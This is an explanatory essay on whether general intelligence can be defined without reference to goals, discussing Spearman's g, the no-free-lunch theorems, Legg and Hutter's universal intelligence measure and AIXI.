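# Can general intelligence be defined without reference to goals?

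## The question and the four things "independent of goals" can mean

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many kinds of problems. Psychologists try to measure it in people and computer scientists try to build it into machines, but neither field has settled on a definition. Part of the disagreement is about whether intelligence can be defined without reference to goals, that is, without saying what would count as using it well.

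A chess program picks moves that win games, a beaver dams streams, and a physicist wants to know why some metals lose their electrical resistance in the cold. Their goals differ, yet most people would rank the physicist as the most intelligent and argue only about the other two. Success at one's own goals can't explain that ranking, since the beaver probably succeeds more often than the physicist. Judging all three by a single goal doesn't help either. Chess would put the program first. Survival is an even worse measure, because, as Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence*, if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

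The ranking therefore seems to rest on something other than any chosen goal. A definition that captured it would let us compare very unlike minds. Separate tests for separate kinds of mind work well enough for children and adults, but they break down across systems that differ in senses, speed and surroundings. This is why Legg and Hutter asked, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), for a definition not limited to particular senses, environments or goals. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) sets much the same requirement and adds species to the list. The definition would also give a clear meaning to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Nobody can assess that claim if having good goals is already part of what "intelligent" means.

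Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions of intelligence by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought it slightly misplaced to ask whether a definition of this sort is right, because it replaces a loose everyday concept with a sharper one. The replacement is more or less satisfactory depending on its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness for science and its simplicity. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which might do well on the last three criteria but is plainly about something else. Everyday rankings like the one above are therefore evidence for or against a definition, though a good definition may overturn a few of them, as the zoological definition of fish did by excluding whales.

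### Agents, environments and goals

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it observes and acts on. Legg and Hutter illustrate both with a repeated game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, winning both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and everything that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are biased, and a good player will notice the bias and switch.

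A *goal* is a standard for ranking outcomes as better or worse, whether the agent holds it or an observer sets it. In the coin game, the payout sets the goal, even if the player is a machine with no interest in money. Similarly, in some formal measures of intelligence, the environment gives the agent a *reward*, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

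A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues as a means. For the physicist, completing a grant application is an instrumental goal, and understanding the metals may be the final one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which calls final goals "terminal", cautions that many goals are vague and that observers often have to infer them from behaviour. Both points apply to the beaver's goals.

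### Four readings

"Independent of goals" can mean at least four things.

A *goal-free* definition mentions no goal or standard of success. People rely on something like it when they call a neighbour clever simply because she knows so much. A *goal-averaged* definition scores performance over many goals and combines the scores with stated weights, much as a school averages marks in ten subjects. A *goal-as-input* definition treats intelligence as the ability to solve whatever problem one is given. A good reference librarian has a modest version of this ability, finding answers to readers' questions on many subjects. On a *goal-neutral* definition, an agent's score does not depend on its final goal, just as a person's score on an eye chart does not depend on what they use their sight for.

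A definition can be independent of goals in one of these senses but not in another. The optician's chart is goal-neutral but not goal-free, because reading the letters correctly is a standard of success. The school average isn't goal-free either, and it may not be goal-neutral. A pupil who cares only about music and leaves the chemistry paper blank lowers her average, though her ability hasn't changed. "Solves whatever you hand over" gives no way to rank a librarian who is better at law against one who is better at botany. To rank them, someone has to decide how much law and botany matter, which turns the goal-as-input definition into a goal-averaged one.

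Legg and Hutter consider the goal-free reading and set it aside. They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but object that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This objection is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what an observer could detect, and later in the same paper they insist on keeping a definition separate from the tests for it. They use the example of randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of significant regularity even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. By the same reasoning, an idle mind could have an intelligence that nobody has observed. The objection does establish that anyone who wants to *measure* intelligence has to supply a standard of success.

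A recent proposal shows how hard it is to leave the standard out even on paper. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of a system $S$ as

$$I(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to distinct inputs (outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other) and $C(S)$ is the length of its full description. A single logic gate has two independent outputs and about four bits of structure, so it scores $\log_2 2 / 4 = 0.25$. Nothing in the fraction refers to a goal. But nothing in it refers to right answers either, and a program that adds two numbers and then scrambles the sum by some short fixed rule would score nearly as well as a program that just adds. Choi's account of knowledge does bring in right answers: a system knows a domain, such as arithmetic,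 if one finite mechanism can produce *correct* outputs over an unbounded range of inputs. Correctness is a standard of success. So the measure is goal-free only as long as the adder and the scrambler get about the same mark.

The orthogonality thesis needs goal-neutrality, which is a weaker requirement. A definition of intelligence is goal-neutral if changing an agent's final goal, with its abilities held fixed, leaves its score unchanged. Classical decision theory assumes goal-neutrality, with independent variables for what an agent knows and what it values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved minds do not divide this way, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for beavers, which presumably learn a lot about running water and nothing about metals. But the objection concerns how minds acquire their abilities,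 and a definition can be goal-neutral even if goals never change in nature while abilities stay fixed. The objection has more force against particular tests. If every animal is clever mainly about its own needs, the choice of test problems determines which animals do well.

### Spearman, the General Problem Solver and seventy definitions

All four readings have precedents. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how finely schoolchildren could discriminate with three senses against three ratings of their intelligence by people who knew them. This gave nine correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. All nine were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38, which Spearman raised to 0.54 after correcting for errors of measurement. From patterns of this kind he inferred a single general factor, *g*, common to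 all intellectual tasks. He had trouble saying what *g* was, and according to Science News' *Essence of g* he thought that it tapped into a "mental energy". In 1904 he defended measuring first and asking about the psychological nature of what was measured later, as physicists had done with electricity.

*g* is closer to a goal-averaged measure than a goal-free one. It looks goal-free because it is a pattern in a table of numbers, but every number came from a standard of success, either whether a child could tell two tones apart or whether a grader thought the child bright. The correlations between these numbers, rather than anyone's opinion, determine the weights in the average. *g* also requires a population. Legg and Hutter complain that an IQ score only places a person relative to a group, and a chess program considered by itself has no *g*.

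A prominent early example of the goal-as-input reading is the General Problem Solver, a computer program described in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959). According to Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), the program was "general" in that its core dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators". Given a starting object and a target, the core picked out a difference between them, looked for an operator relevant to that difference, and tried to apply it, setting new subgoals if the operator did not yet fit. In one recorded run it had to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The core had no knowledge of logic. Programmers had to supply such knowledge in a separate part for each class of problem, and this version had two complete parts, one for symbolic logic and one for the puzzle of ferrying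 missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic part 2,100 and the puzzle part 900. So the program accepted its problem as an input, but only after people had supplied much of the knowledge needed to solve it. A reference page from Taylor & Francis credits it as the first program to separate knowledge of problems from the strategy for solving them, but adds that it never solved a real-world problem.

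Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, and condensed them into one, on which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure, universal intelligence, builds on this wording and sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still includes the 2007 definition among five established ones.

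The seventy definitions agree less than the summary suggests, though. Only about a quarter of them explicitly mention a goal, an end or success. Most of those come from AI researchers, and none come from dictionaries. A majority involve goals only if solving problems and adapting well count as kinds of success. That interpretation is fair, since a problem hardly makes sense without a standard for its solution, but it goes beyond the wording of the definitions.

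Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence as the "ability to carry on abstract thinking" doesn't refer to goals, and neither does V. A. C. Henmon's, "capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter reply in *Universal Intelligence* that Terman has only shifted the difficulty to defining "abstract thinking", and they ask whether Henmon would call a library intelligent. Cyril Burt sought a kind of goal-neutrality by excluding the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry" when measuring intelligence. Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life within their own social setting. His definition accepts any goal but is less neutral than Burt's approach, because a person's score depends on their ambitions as well as their abilities. Taken literally, it gives nearly full marks to someone who wants only to sit in the sun and poor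 marks to someone who wants to cure cancer.

### Bits, programs and the reference machine

An average over problems requires a weight for each problem. If there are infinitely many problems, the weights cannot all be equal, because their total would be infinite. One common solution is to give simpler problems more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity.

A *bit* is a single binary digit, a 0 or a 1, so that $n$ bits distinguish $2^n$ cases. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *reference machine*, the universal computer relative to which one measures program lengths:

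$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the object written as a string of bits, $p$ ranges over programs, $\ell(p)$ is the length of a program and $U$ is the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros. Written out in full, it takes a trillion bits, but a short program can print it with a loop. The number "one trillion" fits into 40 binary digits and the loop takes only a few instructions, so the string's complexity is tiny. A string of a trillion coin tosses can almost never be shortened this much, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-9}$ programs of $n-10$ bits or less. Fewer than one string in 512 can therefore be shortened by ten bits or more.

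The choice of reference machine can matter a little or a lot. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translating program, so changing the machine adds at most that program's length to the complexity of any string. This is negligible when the complexity is a trillion bits, but it can be large relative to the complexity of a short string, since one could design a machine that outputs a particular irregular string from a one-bit program. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents under their measure.

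They give a problem of complexity $K$ the weight $2^{-K}$, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. A 10-bit problem has weight 1/1,024, and a 20-bit problem has a weight slightly under one in a million. No program can compute $K$ for every string, so people can only approximate the weights.

### What to ask of a definition

For any proposed definition, one can ask what counts as success, over which problems, with what weights and using what resources. The answers determine what the definition includes or excludes. For example, they determine whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks above him. If success is winning and the only problem is standard chess, Deep Blue ranks higher. If the problems include chess with altered rules, Kasparov ranks higher because, as Legg and Hutter observe, he would still be a formidable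 player and Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. If altered chess carries almost no weight, Deep Blue ranks higher again.

Resource use is the easiest of these to forget. Legg and Hutter note that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's entry in their collection deals with this by defining intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Under a definition that leaves resources out, someone who guesses the answer after a billion years of trying is as intelligent as someone who sees it at once. Whether that is a defect depends on what the definition is for. A mathematician asking which problems are solvable at all may not mind, but most people who call the physicist intelligent would not say the same of the guesser.

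## The no-free-lunch theorems: search methods compared on every possible problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods get the same score when their results are averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally. A method's success on some problems is offset by failure on others, hence the name. The average is therefore useless for comparing search methods, which is a difficulty for defining general intelligence as doing well at all possible problems, with equal weights to keep any one goal from dominating. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) traces the idea to work on machine learning that Wolpert published in 1992.

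### Three boxes

A search problem here has a finite set of points, $X$, and a function $f$ that gives each point a value from a finite set $Y$. The searcher doesn't know $f$ and can only pick points one at a time, learning the value of each before picking the next. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) mentions drug design, where each point is a mixture of chemicals, its value is the chance of recovery, and learning that value takes an expensive experiment. A search method is a rule that uses the points and values seen so far to choose the next point.

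There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ functions from $X$ to $Y$. Take any two methods $a$ and $b$ that never query the same point twice, any number of queries $m$, and any way $c$ of scoring the values found. Then for every score $k$,

$$\#\{f : c(V(f,m,a)) = k\} = \#\{f : c(V(f,m,b)) = k\}$$

where $V(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that $a$ finds in its first $m$ queries on $f$, and $\#$ counts functions. Whatever score one names, the two methods reach it on equally many functions, so their averages agree too. Suppose the aim is to find a high value. Hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, then does no better on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst, and neither beats picking points at random.

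An example with three closed boxes, A, B and C, shows why. Each box holds either a coin (1) or nothing (0), so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible functions. Two searchers look for a coin, one opening the boxes from left to right and the other from right to left.

| Contents of A, B, C | First coin, opening A, B, C | First coin, opening C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | never | never |
| 0 0 1 | step 3 | step 1 |
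| 0 1 0 | step 2 | step 2 |
| 0 1 1 | step 2 | step 1 |
| 1 0 0 | step 1 | step 3 |
| 1 0 1 | step 1 | step 1 |
| 1 1 0 | step 1 | step 2 |
| 1 1 1 | step 1 | step 1 |

The searchers get different results on four of the eight functions, but their totals match. Each finds its first coin at step one in four cases, at step two in two, and at step three in one, and finds no coin in the remaining case. No other search rule could change these totals, because whichever box a searcher opens first holds a coin in four of the eight cases. If that box is empty, four cases remain, and each of the other two boxes holds a coin in two of them.

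Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count for any finite case. If there are $n$ points and $k$ possible values, observing $m$ of the points leaves $k^{n-m}$ possible functions. For any unseen point and any value, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions assign that value to that point. Observations therefore eliminate functions without making any value at an unseen point more common than another.

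The tie depends on two stipulations that matter for intelligence: methods may not repeat a query, and their effort is measured only in queries. Wolpert and Macready adopted the no-repeat rule because many real algorithms keep no record of the points they have tried, which would complicate the comparison. But a searcher who keeps reopening box A does worse than one who remembers that it was empty, whichever other box holds the coin. Memory therefore helps without any choice of weights, and the theorem leaves it out. The theorem also leaves out computing time, so a method that takes a century to choose each box ties with one that takes a second.

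### Shuffling the boxes

The tie doesn't require all eight functions. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* restates a sharper theorem that Schumacher and colleagues published in 2001. With equal weights, all non-repeating methods perform the same over a set of functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the points always produces another function in the set. The three functions with exactly one coin, 100, 010 and 001, form such a set. Any search order finds the coin after two openings on average, which matches the general formula $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ for functions with $n$ winning points among $|X|$ points.

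Without 001, the set is no longer closed, because shuffling 100 can produce 001. Finding the coin now takes 1.5 steps on average in the order A, B, C and 2.5 in the order C, B, A. Knowing only that a lone coin is never in C makes one order better than another.

Igel and Toussaint extend the condition to unequal weights. The methods tie under every way of scoring them exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same weight. A definition could therefore give each two-coin function a hundred times the weight of each one-coin function, and all methods would still tie.

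Few sets of functions meet the condition. The eight functions form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed under permutation, and the share shrinks extremely fast as points and values increase. This is weak evidence about real problems, because they aren't drawn at random from all sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on how values change between neighbouring points. Heights measured every metre along a hillside change gradually, and shuffling them at random would produce cliffs. A class of problems isn't closed under permutation if it limits the change between neighbours to less than the full range of values, or if it excludes functions with the maximum number of separate dips. One method can beat another on such classes, though the theorem doesn't identify which.

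### From the theorem to "no general intelligence"

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorem to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one. He wrote that the theorem establishes that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. In his view, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also cite the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, to reject as infeasible any definition that covers everything computable.

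The argument has two premises. The first is that a general intelligence would beat chance on average over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally. The second is that no algorithm does this. If both are true, there is no general intelligence.

The second premise is true of *black-box* search, where the searcher learns about the problem only through queries. In many problems, the searcher has other information. Someone who wants the shortest tour of twenty cities usually has a table of distances, and can discard a half-finished route as soon as it is longer than a complete one already found. Wolpert and Macready exclude this technique, known as branch and bound, because it evaluates partial solutions. They point out that people who use the same algorithm for every tour problem are acting as if they didn't know which one they had. This is a fair point about choosing an algorithm,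 but the theorem still doesn't cover an algorithm that reads the distances as it runs.

The first premise is weaker. No one who ranks a physicist above a beaver in intelligence does so by averaging their performance over all functions. On that average, the physicist ties with someone who guesses. By Carnap's test of similarity to the everyday concept, this is a reason to reject the equal average as a definition of general intelligence rather than to conclude that the physicist lacks it.

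Equal weighting doesn't describe any world we face, either. If it did, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times would still have an even chance of landing tails next. Nearly all functions on a large domain are patternless, for the same reason that few strings can be shortened, so a uniform average is mostly an average over noise. Learning and evolution would be pointless in such a world. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that are each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day, a creature receives a number and survives only if its function returns the same number. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if the original population contained all functions equally, the survivors' chance of passing a fourth test on a new number is still only 1 in 19. Even an octopus's specialized skills depend on tomorrow's sea being somewhat like today's.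 Chollet's position therefore assumes a structured world as much as his opponents' does, and they disagree about how widely a single mind can exploit that structure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up this point in his answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compares ways of predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead: after $M$ heads and $N$ tails it gives heads a probability of

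$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

so that four heads in a row raise the estimate from 1/2 to 5/6. A couple of hundred flips bring it close to 73 per cent if that is the true figure, or to 7 per cent if that is. But Laplace's rule can't see order. Given heads, tails, tails, over and over, it settles on one third, while a person soon predicts every flip. More general still is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that considers every computable sequence and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each method copes with a wider range of environments than the one before, at least among environments that "the real world is liable to generate". In the same sense, Yudkowsky argues, humans are more general than octopuses, and can walk on the Moon although evolution never prepared them for it.

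He adds that none of these predictors need do much worse than a constant fifty-fifty forecast if the flips turn out to be patternless. This is true of Laplace's rule, but it understates how much worse the fixed rule does. If a forecaster loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for each outcome to which it gave probability $p$, then over a thousand flips, half of them heads, the fifty-fifty forecast loses 1,000 bits, Laplace's rule about 1,005 and the fixed rule about 1,170. Here Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed rule and also loses less when there is no pattern.

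### Structure alone is not enough

Wolpert's own later account supports neither side completely. The theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating equal weights, according to Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. He regards the uniform average as a tool for finding out what happens under other distributions. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting function $f$, a method's expected score is

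$$\sum_f P(f) \times (\text{the method's expected score on } f)$$

and so depends on how well the method matches the problems that actually come up. Decades of work on tours of cities have presumably produced algorithms that match the tours people care about. This undercuts Chollet's use of the theorem, since his conclusion requires the uniform average to be the one that matters.

But Wolpert also denies that an uneven $P(f)$ justifies any particular method, because all methods tie again when averaged over all possible distributions. To justify a method, one has to specify what structure our world has and show that the method exploits it. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several learning algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Suppose a second scientist keeps the one that does worst. Over all functions, each scientist beats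 the other equally often. Hardly anyone would copy the second scientist, and Wolpert takes this to show that scientists share an assumption about $P(f)$ that they find very hard to write down and never argue about.

Yudkowsky does specify some structure, namely that after a million heads, another head is more likely than a tail. Justifying this by past experience only moves the problem up a level, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with what they call meta-no-free-lunch. If each past problem is treated as a single data point and the next problem as the thing to predict, the same count applies, so past problems favour no particular successor unless one already assumes that they do. This is Hume's problem of induction. It is serious, but it isn't specific to general intelligence, because it applies just as much to the claim that an octopus will go on being good at octopus life. A definition of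 intelligence can state which regularities it rewards without proving that nature is regular.

A shorter reply to the theorem is that generality never required success everywhere. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the no-free-lunch results "uninteresting" because we only need intelligences that perform well in almost all environments. But if each function counts equally, almost all functions are patternless, and no method does better than guessing on them. The reply works only if "almost all" already means almost all of the environments that matter, or that are likely.

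### A free lunch, and how small it is

One way to make the weights uneven is to favour simple functions, as Legg and Hutter favour simple problems. Everitt and colleagues do this with the *universal distribution*,

$$\mathbf{m}(f) = C \cdot 2^{-K(f)}$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ once $X$ and $Y$ are known, and $C$ makes the weights add up to 1. They reason that if some unknown program generated the function, it is more natural to treat programs impartially than to treat functions impartially. Feeding coin tosses to the reference machine as its program yields nearly the same weights.

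This breaks the tie whenever there are enough points. If a row of boxes holds a single coin, "the coin is in the first box" is a short description however long the row is. For some boxes, the description needs at least $\log_2|X| - 1$ bits, because there are too few shorter programs to cover every box. The function with the coin in the first box and a function with the coin in one of those boxes are permutations of each other but have different weights, so the permutation condition fails and some methods do better than others. Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in particular when the score is the number of queries needed to find the highest value.

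They then prove that even the best method can improve on random search only by a constant factor, because the expected number of queries still grows in proportion to $|X|$ for every method. This limit comes from the single-coin rows. It takes about 20 bits to say where the coin is in a row of a million boxes, compared with about a million bits to describe a typical random row. Each single-coin row therefore has a fairly large weight, roughly a constant times one millionth, and there are a million of them, so together they keep a fixed share of the total weight no matter how long the row gets. If all positions are equally likely, no strategy can find the coin in fewer than about half a million openings on average.

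A second proof covers any computable method, under almost any way of scoring. A short program can simulate the method on every function and print the one on which it does worst. That function is nearly as simple as the method, so it gets an appreciable weight. For a method with a 100-bit description, the resulting constant is around $2^{-100}$. With a million boxes, the bound guarantees far less than one opening, which is no restriction. Everitt and colleagues accept that the bound is mainly of theoretical importance and that methods may still differ substantially. "Small" describes how the advantage behaves as problems grow, so it is little guide to how much two methods differ on a problem of ordinary size.

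Simplicity weights help much more with prediction than with search, and prediction methods based on them are optimal in a certain theoretical sense. They help less with search because a searcher can understand a single-coin row perfectly and still not know where to look. A measure that averages over such problems gives some weight to tasks on which intelligence hardly helps, which narrows the gap between clever and dull agents but doesn't necessarily change their ranking.

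### Choosing the weights

A definition that averages over goals therefore has to supply weights, and these must differ between some problems that are shuffles of each other. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this requirement part of the concept of artificial general intelligence. A system is general only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Without these, a claim of generality is undefined rather than false, which is a more careful conclusion than Chollet's. Majumdar adds that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but this is largely because the definition uses pass marks. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving one per cent of the weight to other tasks changes an average by at most 0.01, so only a system already close to the pass mark could stop counting as general.

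Choosing weights is partly a factual matter, but it also brings back a preference among goals. Giving extra weight to "the coin is in A" may just reflect that coins turn up in A more often. But the 1 in the table also means that finding a coin counts as success. For someone who wants an empty box, the boxes are the same but the 0s and 1s are swapped, and no fact about where the coins are determines how much weight that person's goal should get.

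Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any weighting favours simplicity in some language, namely one with short names for whatever the weighting prefers, so simplicity is not an impartial way to decide. "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description for a reader who has memorised the play, but anyone without access to a copy needs the whole text. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give up on absolute simplicity and favour whatever is easy to reach from a particular "information vantage point", meaning all the information one already has. This suits forecasting, where people want to use everything they know, but it would be awkward in a definition of intelligence, because the ranking of two minds could depend on who ranked them.

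Choosing the weights therefore brings back a preference, although a weaker one than wanting something. A school that counts mathematics double has decided that the subject matters more to the average, whether or not any pupil loves it. Similarly, the agents don't have to hold the weights as their own values.

Non-repeating search methods can't be ranked without deciding how to weight the problems. If one method scores higher than another on some function, it must score lower on a different one, because their averages over all functions are equal. Putting enough weight on that other function reverses the order. Wolpert and Macready describe a comparison that needs no weights, in which one method might beat another by a lot on a few functions and lose only narrowly on many, so that it never suffers the largest losses. But preferring that method means caring most about large differences, which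 is also a choice. The physicist's lead over the beaver is harder to reverse than most, since doing so would take a weighting that counts little besides dam building. Most people would call that weighting absurd, but their judgment would rely on a view about which problems matter.

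## Universal intelligence: averaging over all computable environments

Universal intelligence weights environments by their simplicity, so the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume equal weights, don't apply to it. Legg and Hutter built the measure by translating each phrase of their informal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into mathematics.

### From the phrase to the formula

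Legg and Hutter argued in 2006 that a measure of intelligence needs an objective, because intelligence without one would have "no observable consequences". They considered three ways to supply it. A designer could build the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. An examiner could state the goal in words, but even dogs and cats wouldn't understand it. They chose the third way, which is how people train animals. The environment sends the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at each turn, and the agent has to find out what earns it. In a narrow sense the goal is always to earn reward, but in a broader sense it can be almost anything, since an environment can reward winning at chess or solving a puzzle. The drawback is that a low score is ambiguous, because the agent may have failed at the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

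"Ability to achieve" becomes expected total reward, but which agent has the higher total can depend on when you stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but the second pulls ahead after turn 640. The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every turn of delay. With a factor of 0.95, though, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 turns ahead, and Legg and Hutter didn't want a measure that depends on a number somebody has to pick. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, such as one that pays at most $2^{-k}$ on turn $k$. This keeps every total finite and leaves the timing of rewards to each environment. How much patience matters then depends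 on how the environments are weighted, and so on which timings are common among the simple ones.

Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history of interaction. The "wide range" consists of every such rule that a program can compute. A fair coin qualifies, because a program can compute the probabilities even though no program can predict the tosses. A still wider range would include rules with no finite description, and most environments in it would have little structure for an agent to learn.

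The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, and they want the average to reward it even though it sometimes fails. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. An intelligent player learns to say yes every time, but when he says yes to the thirteenth note, the man shoots him. A player who had missed the pattern might have said no and survived. But a game with a hidden exception usually takes longer to describe than the same game without it, so it gets less weight, and the intelligent player should do better on average.

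The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect there. The weights add up to less than 1, because the reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

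An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. For example, it could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Such environments raise every agent's score by the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking.

### Two agents in two environments

Suppose that agents A and B do equally well everywhere except in two environments, with complexities of 5 and 8 bits.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
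|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in Environment 1 (5 bits, weight 1/32) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward in Environment 2 (8 bits, weight 1/256) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Weighted total with the complexities swapped | 0.007 | 0.030 |

A's total is $0.9/32 + 0.1/256 \approx 0.029$. B would win with equal weights, averaging 0.7 to A's 0.5, but A wins because Environment 1 counts eight times as much as Environment 2. A different reference machine might swap the two complexities, and then B would win easily. A much smaller change would also be enough, because A leads only while Environment 1 is more than one bit simpler than Environment 2, and one bit is a tiny difference between two programming languages.

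Some rankings depend less on the choice of weighting. Legg and Hutter describe a series of agents, starting with one that acts at random. The second keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations, and it beats the random agent in almost every environment. The third agent's table covers the last two turns, so it can also exploit an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". The fourth looks two rewards ahead. On a playground slide where resting earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns sixteen times the resting reward, it climbs while the others mostly rest. Each agent can exploit nearly every environment its predecessor can, plus some others, so the order should hold under most weightings, although a bigger table also takes longer to fill. Deep Blue ranks below the agent with the simplest table because it only plays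 chess, which has a small weight.

Most people would accept that order, but they might not accept the human score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and they leave open whether some learning algorithms would outperform people across all computable environments. If a simple algorithm outperformed people, the measure would do badly on Carnap's test of similarity to the everyday concept.

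### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the measure. The score is a weighted sum of expected rewards, so it equals the expected reward when an environment is drawn at random with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and then run. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under these probabilities, which it revises as observations come in. If the two environments above were the only ones, it would start by treating Environment 1 as eight times as likely as Environment 2, and would switch to Environment 2 if the observations fitted only that one. No agent can score higher, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes expected reward over the random draw of environments.

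Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is poor evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the measure is a good one. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no one could build it, but that doesn't count against it here because Legg and Hutter reject resource limits as part of the definition.

The agent with the highest average doesn't do best in every environment, either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's car would presumably drive better than AIXI but do worse at almost everything else.

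### How to make AIXI stupid

In the worst case, the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. Each reference machine has its own AIXI, and Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, whichever machine is used for the test, some other machine's AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. They also prove that any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible score if the machine is chosen to suit it. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice to have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

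The proof relies on the definition's loose requirements for the weights. Every environment must have a positive weight, and the weights must sum to no more than 1. One can therefore shrink all the weights and add the freed weight to any chosen environment.

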